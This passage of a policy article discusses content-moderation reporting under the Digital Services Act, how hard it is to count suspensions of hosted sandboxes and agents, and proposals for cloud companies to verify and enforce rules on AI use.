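Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies and other intermediaries to publish reports on how they moderate content. Small companies, which may well include some sandbox specialists, are exempt. Harbor Hub, Tenki, Isorun, Vercel, Akamai and AWS don't promise to publish enforcement figures in their acceptable-use policies.

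Suspension totals from different companies would be hard to compare. A provider that stops 100 sandboxes under one account could count 100 actions or one, and Google could count projects, users or billing accounts. Many suspensions are for unpaid bills rather than abuse. A useful report would count these separately and state how many suspensions the provider later reversed. Railway says that Google's mistaken action in May extended to "many accounts", which could mean dozens or thousands.

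A separate count for agents would be even less reliable, because the provider would have to either rely on the customer's explanation of who chose each command or count every violation on a product it sells for agents as an agent's.

### Cloud companies as regulators

Before hosted agents were common, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies should have legal obligations related to the development and use of AI. The companies would secure AI systems and infrastructure, keep records to inform policymakers, verify what their customers do, and enforce the rules against those who break them.

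Heim and colleagues cited President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, as an example of the United States beginning to require such records, and explored how the government could add verification and enforcement. The Digital Services Act gives hosting companies a few similar tasks, such as handling complaints and reporting suspected crimes, but it also bans general monitoring duties, which leaves little room for the full verifying role.

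For their own reasons, providers of hosted shells already isolate customers from one another, keep billing records and suspend accounts that cause trouble. Verifying that a customer's activity is permitted is harder, since traffic records don't show whether a target's owner agreed to a test, and closer inspection reduces customers' privacy. Heim and colleagues called balancing confidentiality with reducing risk a critical challenge.

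A legal duty to enforce would help outsiders such as the supplier, who can't rely on the provider's contract. It could also make mistaken suspensions more common. If a government fined providers for acting too late but not for suspending the wrong customer, a cautious provider would close accounts on weak evidence. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring providers to give reasons, hear appeals promptly and use the narrowest measure that stops the harm. Harbor Hub already promises the last of these in its contract.
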